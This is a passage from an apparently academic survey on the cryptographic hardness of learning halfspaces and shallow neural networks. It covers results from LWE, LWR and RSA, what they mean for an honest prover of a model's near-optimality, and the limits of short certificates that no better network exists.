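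If z followed the hidden pattern, the inputs now lie in thin parallel slabs perpendicular to w. Let u = γ(w·x), the position along w measured in cycles. The positive slabs are at integer values of u, and the negative ones are halfway between them. In every other direction, the inputs are still Gaussian. (The errors blur the slabs slightly, so the proof trims the edges to keep them apart, which changes the distribution negligibly.) If z was random, the procedure selects inputs regardless of their position, which gives plain Gaussian inputs with coin-flip labels. By assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell these two data sets apart.

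A halfspace in the original space is of little use on the slabs because the labels alternate. But a polynomial in u can change sign between one slab and the next. For the five slabs nearest the centre,

p(u) = (u² − 1/16)(u² − 9/16) = u⁴ − (5/8)u² + 9/256

has the right signs:

| u | Label | p(u) | Sign correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 0.04 | yes |
| ±1/2 | − | −0.06 | yes |
| ±1 | + | 0.41 | yes |
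| ±3/2 | − | 3.69 | no |
| ±2 | + | 13.54 | yes |

Beyond its last root, the polynomial stays positive, so it is wrong on the remaining negative slabs and right on the positive ones. Adding four more roots corrects two more negative slabs. Because the inputs are Gaussian along w, very few inputs fall in slabs far from the centre. With enough roots to reach three standard deviations from the centre, the polynomial is wrong on about 0.13% of the data.

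The last step turns the polynomial into a halfspace. If the learner receives u, u², u³ and u⁴ instead of just u, then p(u) > 0 is a linear condition on its inputs, with weights 0, −5/8, 0 and 1 and threshold −9/256. The reduction has no access to w, so it cannot compute u. But u is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so any polynomial in u is a weighted sum of products of those coordinates. The reduction therefore gives the learner all products up to the polynomial's degree. For two coordinates and degree 4, there are 15 products, counting the constant. Some halfspace over these products matches the sign of the polynomial on every input.

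Suppose an efficient learner beats chance whenever a good halfspace exists. Given examples of unknown origin, we can run the reduction, train the learner on the result and test its model on fresh examples. The model's true loss is exactly one half if the labels are coin flips, and lower if there is a hidden direction. When the gap is one percentage point, about 106,000 test examples are enough to tell the two cases apart with 99% confidence. This would solve continuous LWE. The test uses only the model's predictions, so the learner may return any model that can be run efficiently.

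### How good the hidden halfspace can be

The learner receives N inputs, one for each product, and N grows quickly. For n = 100 and γ = 20, reaching three standard deviations requires a polynomial of degree 240, which gives about 10⁸⁸ products. The construction is useful only for much larger n. The degree must be somewhat above √n to cover most of the slabs, and at that degree N is roughly 2 to the power √n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If solving LWE takes nearly 2ⁿ steps, it takes more steps than any fixed power of N.

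Raising the degree lowers the hidden halfspace's loss but also increases N, which weakens the lower bound relative to the size of the learner's input. Tiegel's theorem expresses this trade-off with two constants, 0 < c < c′ < 1. It assumes that no algorithm solves continuous LWE in 2^(n^δ) steps for any δ < 1, and proves that there are data with N-dimensional inputs such that

- some halfspace has loss at most exp(−Ω((log N)^(1−c′))), and
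- no algorithm with at most exp(Ω((log N)^(1+c))) steps and examples finds a model of any form with loss below 1/2 − exp(−Ω((log N)^(1+c))).

The halfspace's loss tends to zero as N grows, while the best loss an efficient learner can guarantee tends to one half. The time bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in N, but its exponent grows slowly. Ignoring constants and taking c and c′ close to 1/2, the bound is about N^3.7 for a million inputs, where the halfspace misclassifies 2.4% of the data. For 10²⁴ inputs it is about N^7.4, and the halfspace misclassifies 0.06%. The theorem therefore doesn't establish anything definite about a particular N.

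The first line can't be strengthened much. Tiegel notes that efficient learning is possible even when the best loss is on the order of (log N)/N. In the hard data, each input has a fixed label, so the difficulty doesn't come from random labelling errors. The halfspace is wrong only on the few inputs in distant negative slabs.

Amit Daniely had proved hardness with the same error levels in 2016, from a different assumption. An XOR formula is a list of constraints, each requiring the XOR of a few true-or-false variables to have a given value. When the constraints are random and numerous, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumed that no efficient algorithm can certify that a random formula is far from satisfiable, a task called strong refutation, and showed that an efficient learner for halfspaces would yield such an algorithm. This assumption is a variant of Feige's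 hypothesis about random 3-SAT, and it is not known to follow from the hardness of any worst-case problem. Tiegel reached the same conclusion from the assumed hardness of worst-case lattice problems.

Milder noise helps a learner only partly. Under Massart noise, a halfspace determines the true labels, and each label is flipped with a probability that depends on the input but never exceeds η. Efficient algorithms can reach a loss close to η. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves, assuming LWE is hard, that efficient algorithms cannot do better than a constant times η, even when the true rule's loss is close to zero because large flipping probabilities are rare. If η is 10% and the best halfspace errs on 0.1% of the data, an efficient prover can return a model with about 10% loss, which is much better than guessing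 but too high for a buyer who set ε at 2 points.

### Gaussian inputs

The inputs in Tiegel's first construction are products of one another, which makes them far from Gaussian. The result may therefore not apply to a protocol that only has to be complete for Gaussian inputs. To cover this case, Tiegel keeps the original inputs of continuous LWE and labels each one +1 if z is in the first half of its cycle and −1 if it is in the second. The labels then form parallel stripes across the Gaussian inputs.

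A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, along the edge of a stripe, does slightly better than guessing. On each side of the boundary, it is right on the first stripe, wrong on the second, right on the third and so on. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the centre, so each stripe where the halfspace is right contains slightly more data than the next one, where it is wrong. The total advantage over guessing is about 0.1/γ, so with γ = 20 the halfspace has a loss of 49.5%. If ε is 0.25 percentage points, a near-optimal model must have a loss of at most 49.75%, and finding one would distinguish the stripes from random labels.

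Since γ is about 2√n, this argument applies when ε is proportional to 1/√n. Larger values of ε require wider stripes, so that the first one contains more of the data. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) widens the stripes by starting from LWE with a secret that has few nonzero entries. It converts this into a continuous problem with stripes about ε wide, improving on an earlier conversion whose stripes narrowed as the number of examples grew.

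Their theorem assumes that no algorithm solves LWE in 2^(n^(1−c)) steps for any constant c > 0. It then holds for ε slightly below 1/√(log n) and smaller. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, any agnostic learner for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs takes at least

n^((1/(ε√(log n)))^a)

steps, for every constant a < 2, or 2^(n^0.99) steps if that is fewer. The second bound is there because brute force solves the problem in about 2ⁿ steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, however small ε is.

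For a single ReLU with squared loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same stripes. The best ReLU has a weaker correlation with them than the best halfspace, proportional to the square of the stripe width, so the bound is weaker. It requires ε to be slightly below 1/(log n)², and the exponent of n becomes (1/(ε(log n)²))^a for every a < 1/2. With a million inputs and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that exponent is only about 2.3. The result is useful because it shows a dependence on a power of 1/ε, where earlier bounds had only log(1/ε).

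The ReLU-learning algorithm in the previous section runs in 2^O(1/ε) steps times a polynomial in n. It does not contradict the hardness result, because it requires inputs of length at most 1, and a Gaussian input with 10,000 coordinates has a length of about 100.

### Polynomial regression almost matches the bound

The fastest known algorithm for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs is L1 polynomial regression, which Kalai and others published in 2008. It finds the polynomial p of degree k that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the training examples, where each label y is +1 or −1. It then picks a threshold t and outputs +1 wherever p(x) > t. Finding p is a linear program, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

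The algorithm works because, on Gaussian inputs, every halfspace has a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² that is within ε of it on average. The best halfspace H differs from the label by 2 wherever it is wrong, so its average distance from the labels is 2·L(H), and the average distance of the polynomial close to it is at most 2·L(H) + ε. The polynomial p that the regression finds does at least as well, apart from sampling error. If the threshold t is then chosen at random between −1 and 1, the classifier mislabels x with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. Its expected loss is therefore at most L(H) + ε/2, and trying many thresholds finds one that does as well as the average.

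A polynomial of degree 1/ε² in n variables has about n^(1/ε²) coefficients, and this number determines the running time. The learner is improper because it outputs a polynomial threshold function rather than a halfspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention a more recent proper learner that takes n^poly(1/ε) steps.

Before 2023, the best lower bound for all algorithms was one by Klivans and Kothari. It assumes that noisy parities on k of n positions take about n^k steps to learn. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, with natural logarithms, a taken close to 2 and constants ignored, the exponents are:

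| Result | Exponent of n | Value | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 polynomial regression | 1/ε² | 100 | 10³⁰⁰ |
| Lower bound from LWE | 1/(ε² log n) | 14 | 10⁴³ |
| Lower bound from sparse noisy parities | log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 10⁷ |

The constants could change these numbers considerably, but the table shows how much the LWE bound added and that a gap remains at moderate ε. The gap matters less for smaller ε. When ε is a small negative power of n, the factor log n is negligible compared with 1/ε².

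For a fixed ε, regression takes polynomial time because the exponent, 1/ε², is constant. But an algorithm with an exponent of 100 is impractical, and double efficiency requires time polynomial in 1/ε, which regression does not achieve. The lower bound shows that no algorithm for Gaussian inputs can meet this requirement if LWE is as hard as assumed.

When the inputs are Gaussian, polynomial-time algorithms can reach a weaker target, a loss of C·L(H) + ε for some constant C. The hard stripes don't contradict this guarantee because the best halfspace has almost 50% loss on them, so a coin flip would meet it even with C = 1.02. According to Tiegel, every known lower bound for Gaussian inputs has this property, and it would be "very desirable" to find one that does not. The known bounds therefore apply to data that no buyer would want to use a halfspace for, whereas in the distribution-free case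 the halfspace that the learner fails to find would have been excellent.

### Halfspaces through the origin

A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin has no threshold to learn, only a direction, which might make the prover's task easier. The 2023 proof does not rule this out. It considers two parallel halfspaces on either side of a stripe and shows that at least one of them beats chance, but it does not identify the better one. At least one of the two boundaries must miss the origin, so the better halfspace may be one that has a threshold to learn.

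Huang and Juba (2026) close this gap in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. They work directly with the halfspace through the origin whose boundary runs along the stripes. Its advantage over guessing is an average of a square wave representing the stripes, weighted by the Gaussian density on one side of the origin. They break the square wave into sine waves and show that the first contributes most of the advantage, which gives a lower bound on the total advantage. Tiegel's argument also used a halfspace through the origin, but for a narrower range of ε.

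Under the same assumption about LWE, they conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm comes within 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) of the best halfspace through the origin, for any c > 0. They define the learner's task as returning such a halfspace, but the test against random labels would work equally well if the learner returned any other model. Known algorithms come within any constant ε of the best halfspace in polynomial time, and within about 1/√(log n) in quasi-polynomial time.

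### How firm the assumption is in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said that the findings leave intact the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and that these standards "rely on different math principles". Two of these standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on a variant of LWE.

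That is reassuring for the halfspace results, but only indirectly. The standards use Module-LWE, whose random vectors have an algebraic structure that makes encryption faster, while the halfspace results use plain LWE, whose vectors are independent and have no such structure. An algorithm for one does not automatically solve the other. However, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks on structured lattices ignore the structure. A practical attack on plain LWE would therefore probably have threatened the standards too.

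In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain module lattices, a theoretical setback for the structured variant. For a fixed number of components, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, where n is the size of each component. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic reported no faster attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and CIRG considers other results in the same collection evidence for their security. The joint statement describes the December weaknesses as unrelated to these papers.

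If someone extended the quantum algorithm to plain LWE, the worst-case lattice problems would no longer support the halfspace results. LWE might still be too hard for a prover with an ordinary computer, but that would be a separate assumption. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts how an earlier attempt at a quantum attack failed. In August 2026, three other researchers showed within weeks that Simon's algorithm cannot work, however one repairs its analysis.

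The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects LWE, but not enough to matter here. An attacker can express the search for an LWE secret as a satisfiability problem and apply the new algorithms to it. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote from Nigel Smart's prompts, does this for structured LWE with binary secrets, then extends the method to unstructured LWE. In the structured case, the attack divides the exponent by about the square root of a logarithm. The halfspace results assume only that no algorithm lowers the exponent from n to n^(1−c) for a constant c > 0, so their assumption survives for the same reason as the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

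A direct attack on unstructured LWE has similar limits. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes 2^Θ(n/log log n) steps and handles either a polynomial modulus with very small errors or polynomial errors with a somewhat larger modulus. The algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of log log n, which is again less than any power of n.

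An algorithm for LWE could break the assumption behind both halfspace results while still being far too slow to make LWE easy. If it ran in 2^√n steps, Tiegel's distribution-free argument would prove nothing, because N is already larger than 2^√n. Daniely's result would still hold, since it does not use lattices. For Gaussian inputs, the remaining bound would be the much weaker one from sparse noisy parities.

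### What a prover faces for any class that contains halfspaces

A buyer will usually want a comparison with a richer class than halfspaces, and this cannot make the prover's task easier. If H contains every halfspace, then L(H) is at most the loss of the best halfspace, so any near-optimal model for H must do nearly as well as that halfspace. On Tiegel's distribution-free data, this means beating chance by a wide margin. Nearly every class of networks for yes-or-no labels contains every halfspace. Even a single ReLU with a final threshold can compute any halfspace, because the ReLU's output is positive on exactly one side of a hyperplane.

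If the prover and verifier were both efficient, the program M that simulates them would be an efficient learner for H. So under the LWE assumption, no doubly efficient protocol can verify near-optimality over such a class for every distribution. Setting ε at 45 percentage points or allowing any constant slack α does not help, because the best halfspace's loss tends to zero. Letting the prover return a much larger network or another kind of model does not help either. Membership queries also fail to help, since Feldman's reduction removes them when the protocol must work for every distribution.

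Even if completeness is required only for Gaussian inputs, a prover with only random examples cannot run in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. For a fixed ε, L1 regression lets the prover succeed in polynomial time over halfspaces, but this guarantee does not extend to every richer class.

The hard data here are easier to produce than the samples in the NP-hardness proofs. Anyone can generate them from a random direction w, and efficient provers fail for almost every choice of w. A hospital's scans presumably contain no such hidden pattern either, but if they did, an honest seller could not find a model that predicts the labels better than a coin flip, or tell the scans from ones with meaningless labels.

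A network with one threshold neuron for each boundary between slabs can reproduce nearly all the labels in Tiegel's distribution-free data. If H contains such networks, L(H) is nearly zero on this data, even though an efficient prover cannot do better than guessing.

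## Shallow networks that are hard to find although a perfect one exists

On the hard data of the previous section, even the best halfspace makes a few errors, so an honest prover would have to both find a good model and show that no halfspace does much better. If some network in the class fits the data perfectly, the second task is unnecessary, and the verifier only has to test the prover's network on fresh examples. But an efficient prover may still fail to find such a network, because finding one can be as hard as breaking a code.

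### Labels made by decryption

Servedio traces this argument to Kearns and Valiant. In a public-key cryptosystem, the recipient publishes a key that lets anyone encrypt a message and keeps a secret key for decryption. Suppose each message is a single bit. An eavesdropper can encrypt random bits with the public key to create labelled examples, where each input is a ciphertext and its label is the original bit. If the class H contains the decryption function, L(H) is zero. But a learner that beat guessing on these examples could read bits from new ciphertexts without the secret key. So if the cryptosystem is secure, no efficient learner can beat guessing, whatever kind of model it returns.

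This applies to small networks only if decryption is a simple function. Servedio illustrates how to simplify decryption, using a version of the RSA cryptosystem as the example. It encrypts x as x³ mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes, and decrypts by raising the ciphertext to a secret power mod N. With the primes 5 and 11, N is 55 and the secret power is 27. The message 2 is encrypted as 8, and decrypting gives 8²⁷ mod 55 = 2.

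Raising a number to a large power seems to take a deep circuit, but the eavesdropper can do the repeated squaring in advance. For 8, this gives the list 8, 9, 26, 16, 36, which are its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers mod 55. If the learner receives this list as its input, decryption only has to multiply the entries for the exponents 1, 2, 8 and 16, since these exponents add up to 27. The secret key determines only which entries to multiply. Anyone can compute the list from the ciphertext, so it doesn't make the learner's task easier.

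With this trick, Kearns and Valiant proved that networks of majority gates (threshold neurons with equal weights) are hard to learn even when the number of layers is constant. Their result assumes that problems such as factoring are hard, which is false for quantum computers.

### Intersections of halfspaces

Klivans and Sherstov needed only two layers in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2009) because they started from cryptosystems by Regev in which decryption is little more than a weighted sum. In one of them, the public key is a list of LWE examples, such as the toy instance in the previous section with the secret (3, 5) modulo 11. To encrypt 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the examples. For instance, the first and third, (2, 7) with label 9 and (9, 6) with label 1, add up to (0, 2) with label 10. To encrypt 1, the sender also adds 5, about half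 of 11, to the label, which gives (0, 2) with label 4.

The holder of the secret decrypts a ciphertext (a₁, a₂) with label b by computing

S = b − 3a₁ − 5a₂.

The first ciphertext gives S = 0. The second gives −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The errors in the public key can shift these values slightly, but not from near 0 to near 5. The bit is therefore 1 exactly when S stays away from every multiple of 11. For the multiple 11k, this means

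(S − 11k + 2.5)(S − 11k − 2.5) > 0.

In the toy instance, S lies between −80 and 10, so nine of these conditions are enough. Each is quadratic in the inputs, so it becomes a halfspace if the learner also receives all pairwise products of the inputs, as Tiegel did for polynomials. Decryption is then an intersection (AND) of halfspaces, which is a network with one hidden layer of threshold neurons. The full construction needs a polynomial number of halfspaces. Adding inputs that are always zero makes this number smaller than any chosen power of the number of inputs.

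Klivans and Sherstov conclude that, if certain shortest-vector problems on lattices are hard to approximate within a factor of about n^1.5, then for every constant c > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm learns intersections of n^c halfspaces in n dimensions. This holds even if the learner may return any model and only has to beat random guessing by 1 over some polynomial. The same is true for two-layer networks of majority gates. Blum and Rivest's theorem needed only two halfspaces, but it applied only to learners that return a network of that same form. Klivans and Sherstov's result also applies to a polynomial-time prover that may return a much larger network.

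Membership queries would help on this data because they let the learner decrypt ciphertexts of its choice. In the toy instance, the ciphertext (1, 0) with label b decrypts to 0 when b is between 1 and 5, and the midpoint of that range, 3, is the first entry of the secret. For richer classes, Servedio reports that Angluin and Kharitonov proved hardness even with queries, using cryptosystems designed to withstand this kind of attack.

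### Fewer halfspaces and fewer inputs

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning even an intersection of two halfspaces, as Tiegel (2026) points out in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*. That paper proves that learning is hard when the number of halfspaces grows faster than log log N, where N is the number of inputs, if lattice problems resist subexponential-time quantum algorithms. Daniely and Vardi (2021) had already proved hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows without limit, however slowly, but under the less standard assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

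Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, instead reduces the number of inputs that the hidden function reads. The eavesdropper replaces each coordinate of a ciphertext by a table of its products with every possible secret entry. For the coordinate 2 in the toy ciphertext, the table lists 2·0, 2·1, 2·2 and so on modulo 11:

0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.

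Decryption uses only the entry for 5, which is 10, one entry from the other table, and the label b. It reads the same positions in every ciphertext because the secret doesn't change. One table can also cover several coordinates, which means decryption reads fewer entries, but the tables become much larger. Rounding the entries saves more bits, since decryption only has to distinguish values near 0 from values near half the modulus.

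A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. Vardi proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on log N of N bits from perfectly labeled examples, even if the algorithm's output need not be a junta. The same hardness holds for decision trees with at most N leaves, and for intersections of at most N halfspaces that together depend on only log N inputs. With a million inputs, only about 20 matter, but there are roughly 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20.

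This result assumes that LWE has no algorithm running in 2^O(n^β) steps for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1, such as 0.51. Under the stronger assumption that no 2^o(n) algorithm exists, Vardi shows that searching through all sets of log N inputs is close to the fastest possible method. The stronger assumption is less secure because known algorithms come much closer to refuting it. Hu's algorithm from the previous section already takes only 2^o(n) steps for somewhat different moduli and error sizes.

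### ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs

Tables and products of ciphertexts are far from Gaussian, so these results don't apply to a protocol that has to be complete only for Gaussian inputs. For noiseless labels on Gaussian inputs, the starting point is instead Learning with Rounding (LWR), which replaces the random error in LWE with rounding. For example, with the secret (3, 5) modulo 11, the label could be 0 if the weighted sum is at most 5 and 1 otherwise. The input (2, 7) has the sum 3·2 + 5·7 = 41, which is 8 modulo 11, so it gets the label 1. The label is a fixed function of the input, so a network can fit it perfectly. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish LWR labels from rounded random numbers.

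Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, transfer LWR to Gaussian inputs with a refined version of a method by Daniely and Vardi. The sign of a Gaussian coordinate is a random bit, so anyone with a bit-string example can turn it into a Gaussian input by giving each bit a random magnitude. But a ReLU network with moderate weights cannot jump from 0 to 1 at zero. It has to rise along a ramp, and it misreads any coordinate that falls on the ramp. Daniely and Vardi therefore use the label

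max(0, y − bad(z)),

where y is the original label and bad(z) is large if some coordinate of the Gaussian input z falls on a ramp. Such inputs get the label 0, and most others keep y. One can compute the new label from y and z without knowing the secret. With 100 coordinates and ramps from −0.001 to 0.001, about 8% of inputs have a coordinate on a ramp.

Daniely and Vardi's method adds two hidden layers to the original network, which gave a hardness result for three hidden layers. Chen and colleagues add only one. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm learns ReLU networks with two hidden layers, polynomial size and polynomially bounded weights from noiseless labels on standard Gaussian inputs, unless LWR with a polynomial modulus has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. The result rules out reaching a squared loss of 1 over some polynomial in the dimension d. A buyer with a fixed ε might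 accept a larger loss, so this theorem alone doesn't rule out a prover for that buyer. For deeper networks of constant depth, they show that even a learner who can query any input cannot reach some small constant loss if LWE is hard.

The evidence that LWR is hard is weaker than the evidence for LWE. When the modulus is polynomial, the standard proof that LWR is as hard as LWE requires fixing the number of examples in advance and choosing the parameters to suit it. Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, removes this restriction by rounding many secret sums together and adding up the results modulo q, so that a single choice of parameters works for every polynomial number of examples. Assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum algorithms, Qian proves that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from noiseless labels, even for improper quantum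 learners. The main theorems have been checked in the proof assistant Lean. However, the inputs are uniform on a finite grid, so the result does not replace the one for Gaussian inputs.

The known proof for networks with a single hidden layer needs a little noise. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) starts from continuous LWE, where the label z is the fractional part of γ(w·x) plus a small error. Applying a zigzag function to z, such as the distance from z to the nearest whole number, gives a new label without jumps. A small error in z then causes only a small error in the new label, and additional Gaussian noise makes the total error almost exactly Gaussian.

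A network with one hidden layer can reproduce the zigzag over any bounded range with about one ReLU per corner. For d = 100 and γ = 20, covering four standard deviations on each side takes about 320 ReLUs. In general, the theorem applies to any width that grows faster than √(d log d), and to Gaussian noise with variance 1 over any polynomial in d. If lattice problems are hard for quantum algorithms, no polynomial-time learner does noticeably better than always predicting the average label. The distance to the nearest whole number has a variance of about 0.02, so a buyer who sets ε to 0.01 would reject the constant prediction but accept the zigzag network. The verifier's simple test still works because the noise is far smaller than ε.

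| Result | Network | Inputs | Label noise | Assumed hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | AND of n^c halfspaces | Encoded ciphertexts | None | Lattice problems |
| Vardi | AND of halfspaces that read few inputs | Tables made from ciphertexts | None | LWE, in subexponential time |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU, two hidden layers | Gaussian | None | LWR, in quasi-polynomial time |
| Qian | ReLU, two hidden layers | Uniform on a grid | None | Lattice problems, for quantum algorithms |
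| Li and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Gaussian | Small, Gaussian | Lattice problems, for quantum algorithms |

It remains open whether a network with one hidden layer is hard to find on Gaussian inputs without noise. If a cosine replaces the zigzag and the noise is exponentially small, lattice reduction finds the hidden direction in polynomial time. Li and colleagues call such methods brittle and doubt their practical value, since real data always contain more noise.

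### Networks that an efficient prover can find

Li and colleagues construct a network in which all the ReLUs share the same weight direction w, and coefficients of opposite sign make the output rise and fall. Efficient algorithms exist for several classes that exclude such networks.

One is the class of sums of ReLUs with positive coefficients and no biases (constants added inside the ReLUs). Such a sum is convex, so it cannot zigzag. For noiseless labels on Gaussian inputs, *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the number of ReLUs k. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a similar result. Earlier algorithms took more than polynomial time in k or 1/ε, or needed strong conditions on the weights.

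Diakonikolas and colleagues first subtract the linear part of the labels, which leaves a weighted sum of the absolute values |wᵢ·x|. They then pick a random probe direction u and estimate a matrix in which each hidden direction wᵢ is weighted in proportion to a high power of |wᵢ·u|. If |w₁·u| is twice as large as the others, the 20th power gives w₁ about a million times as much weight, other things being equal. The matrix's leading eigenvector then points almost along w₁. Repeating this with many probes gives a list of rough guesses at the hidden directions. The algorithm repeatedly refines and prunes this list, then fits the coefficients by regression. It returns a linear function plus at most k absolute values, which is a network of about 2k ReLUs.

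The honest prover and the verifier can therefore both be efficient for this class. The NP-hardness of fitting even two such ReLUs to an arbitrary sample doesn't apply, because the inputs are Gaussian and the prover may return a slightly larger network.

With coefficients of both signs but still no biases, the best known algorithms take (dk/ε)^O(k) steps. Ignoring constants, for d = 100 and ε = 0.1 that is about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps for three ReLUs and 10⁸⁶ for twenty. Polynomial time is possible for larger k if the weight vectors are not too close to being linearly dependent. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a prover with queries can learn any network with one hidden layer in time polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and the size of the weights.

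### A prover that planted the key

Suppose two sellers each offer a network for the ciphertext data of Klivans and Sherstov, and both follow the protocol honestly. The first seller generated the cryptosystem's keys, so it can write the secret key into the network's weights and have a perfect model without seeing any examples. The second seller has only the examples, as many as it can process, and cannot do better than guessing if the cryptosystem is secure. The buyer applies the same test to both networks and accepts only the first.

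For n = 500 and a modulus of about n², the secret takes up about 9,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. The second seller can't make up for not having it with any polynomial amount of data or computing. The data determine the secret, but the seller has no efficient way to extract it.

Inside knowledge can therefore matter more than computing power, so the definition of completeness has to specify what the honest prover receives. If the prover is given the key, the protocol can be doubly efficient, because the argument about the program M does not cover a prover that starts with the answer. Proofs of NP statements often work this way: an efficient prover receives a solution in advance. Soundness is unaffected, since it already holds against provers that know the key. But completeness no longer covers an honest seller without the key. The first seller's success is also no evidence that it can train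 networks on other data.

### A laboratory that made its own data

Whether a laboratory that generates its own training data is in the first seller's position depends on how it made the labels. If it labelled the inputs with its own network, that network is already a perfect model for the data. This happens in distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a large one. The laboratory can hand over the large network at once, but if the buyer insists on a small one, the laboratory still has to search for it.

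If the laboratory chose each answer first and built a question around it, it may know no more than the second seller. The eavesdropper in Kearns and Valiant's argument generates data this way. She can produce unlimited correctly labelled examples, yet she cannot decrypt a ciphertext that someone else sends. Likewise, a laboratory that writes factoring exercises by multiplying random primes knows every answer in its data set without having a method for factoring.

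A laboratory may also have a record of the steps that produced its labels. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers one threshold neuron that repeatedly reads a string of bits and appends its output to the string. This neuron can carry out any polynomial-time computation with only polynomial overhead. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict its final answers from examples that show only the inputs and those answers, without the intermediate bits.

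The intermediate bits make the problem easy. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the learner then only has to find a neuron that predicts every next bit. Each bit gives a linear inequality in the neuron's weights, just as in learning a single halfspace without noise. A laboratory that kept the intermediate bits could act as an efficient honest prover even if it had lost the weights. The buyer could check the laboratory's model using only final answers.

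But the records have to be consistent. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can become hard again when two neurons contribute records on different inputs, even if both neurons always reach the same final answer and every record is labelled with its source. The learner can fit each neuron separately, but each fit is reliable only on the kind of input its neuron handled, and the learner may be unable to tell which kind a new input is. In another of their settings, the records are an unlabelled mixture, and a small set filtered to a single source is enough to make learning easy.

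These advantages apply only to data that the laboratory generated. If a hospital labels its scans by later diagnosis, no seller has planted a network that predicts those labels, and an honest prover has to learn from the examples.

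## Proving that no better network exists

A seller may have the best network in the class because it got lucky, searched for a long time or generated the data itself. Even then, the buyer needs evidence that L(H) is nearly as high as the seller's loss before accepting the network, unless that loss is almost zero.

### A claim about every network

The claim that some network errs on at most 10 of 1,000 examples has a short proof, which is the network itself (as long as its weights have a limited number of digits). A single network would be enough to disprove the claim that every network in the class errs on more than 10, but proving that claim requires ruling out all of them. The claim belongs to the class coNP, which consists of statements whose negations have short proofs.

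Deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a sample is NP-complete, so deciding that no such network fits is coNP-complete, or as hard as any problem in coNP. If every true statement of this kind had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Particular samples can still have a short certificate. In the set-splitting example with the subsets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, the certificate is that two of the three elements must share a part. But nobody knows a method that produces a short certificate for every sample that no such network fits.

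Programs that solve satisfiability problems face the same obstacle. When a formula has no satisfying assignment, they output a certificate, usually a long chain of deductions. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest certificates at recent competitions reached terabyte size. It also notes that for some families of formulas, the shortest certificate in resolution, a standard deduction system, grows exponentially with the formula's size.

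A buyer who only wants a rough bound faces the same problem. The reduction by Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues can turn a satisfiable formula into a sample on which some halfspace is right 99% of the time, and an unsatisfiable formula into a sample on which every halfspace is right at most 51% of the time. If every sample made from an unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate that no halfspace reaches 99% accuracy, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

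### Two regions that no threshold gets right together

Short certificates exist for very simple classes. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with thresholds on a line. The input is a number x between 0 and 1, such as a scaled blood test result. A threshold t labels x as 0 if x is below t and as 1 otherwise.

A certificate of loss for this class consists of two positions a and b, with a ≤ b. Region A contains the examples with label 1 to the left of a, and region B contains the examples with label 0 from b onwards. If t is below a, the threshold outputs 1 from a onwards and is wrong on all of B. If t is at least a, it outputs 0 to the left of a and is wrong on all of A. So L(H) is at least the smaller of the two regions' shares of the data.

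Suppose the data have these weights, with the labels evenly mixed within each range:

| Range of x | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
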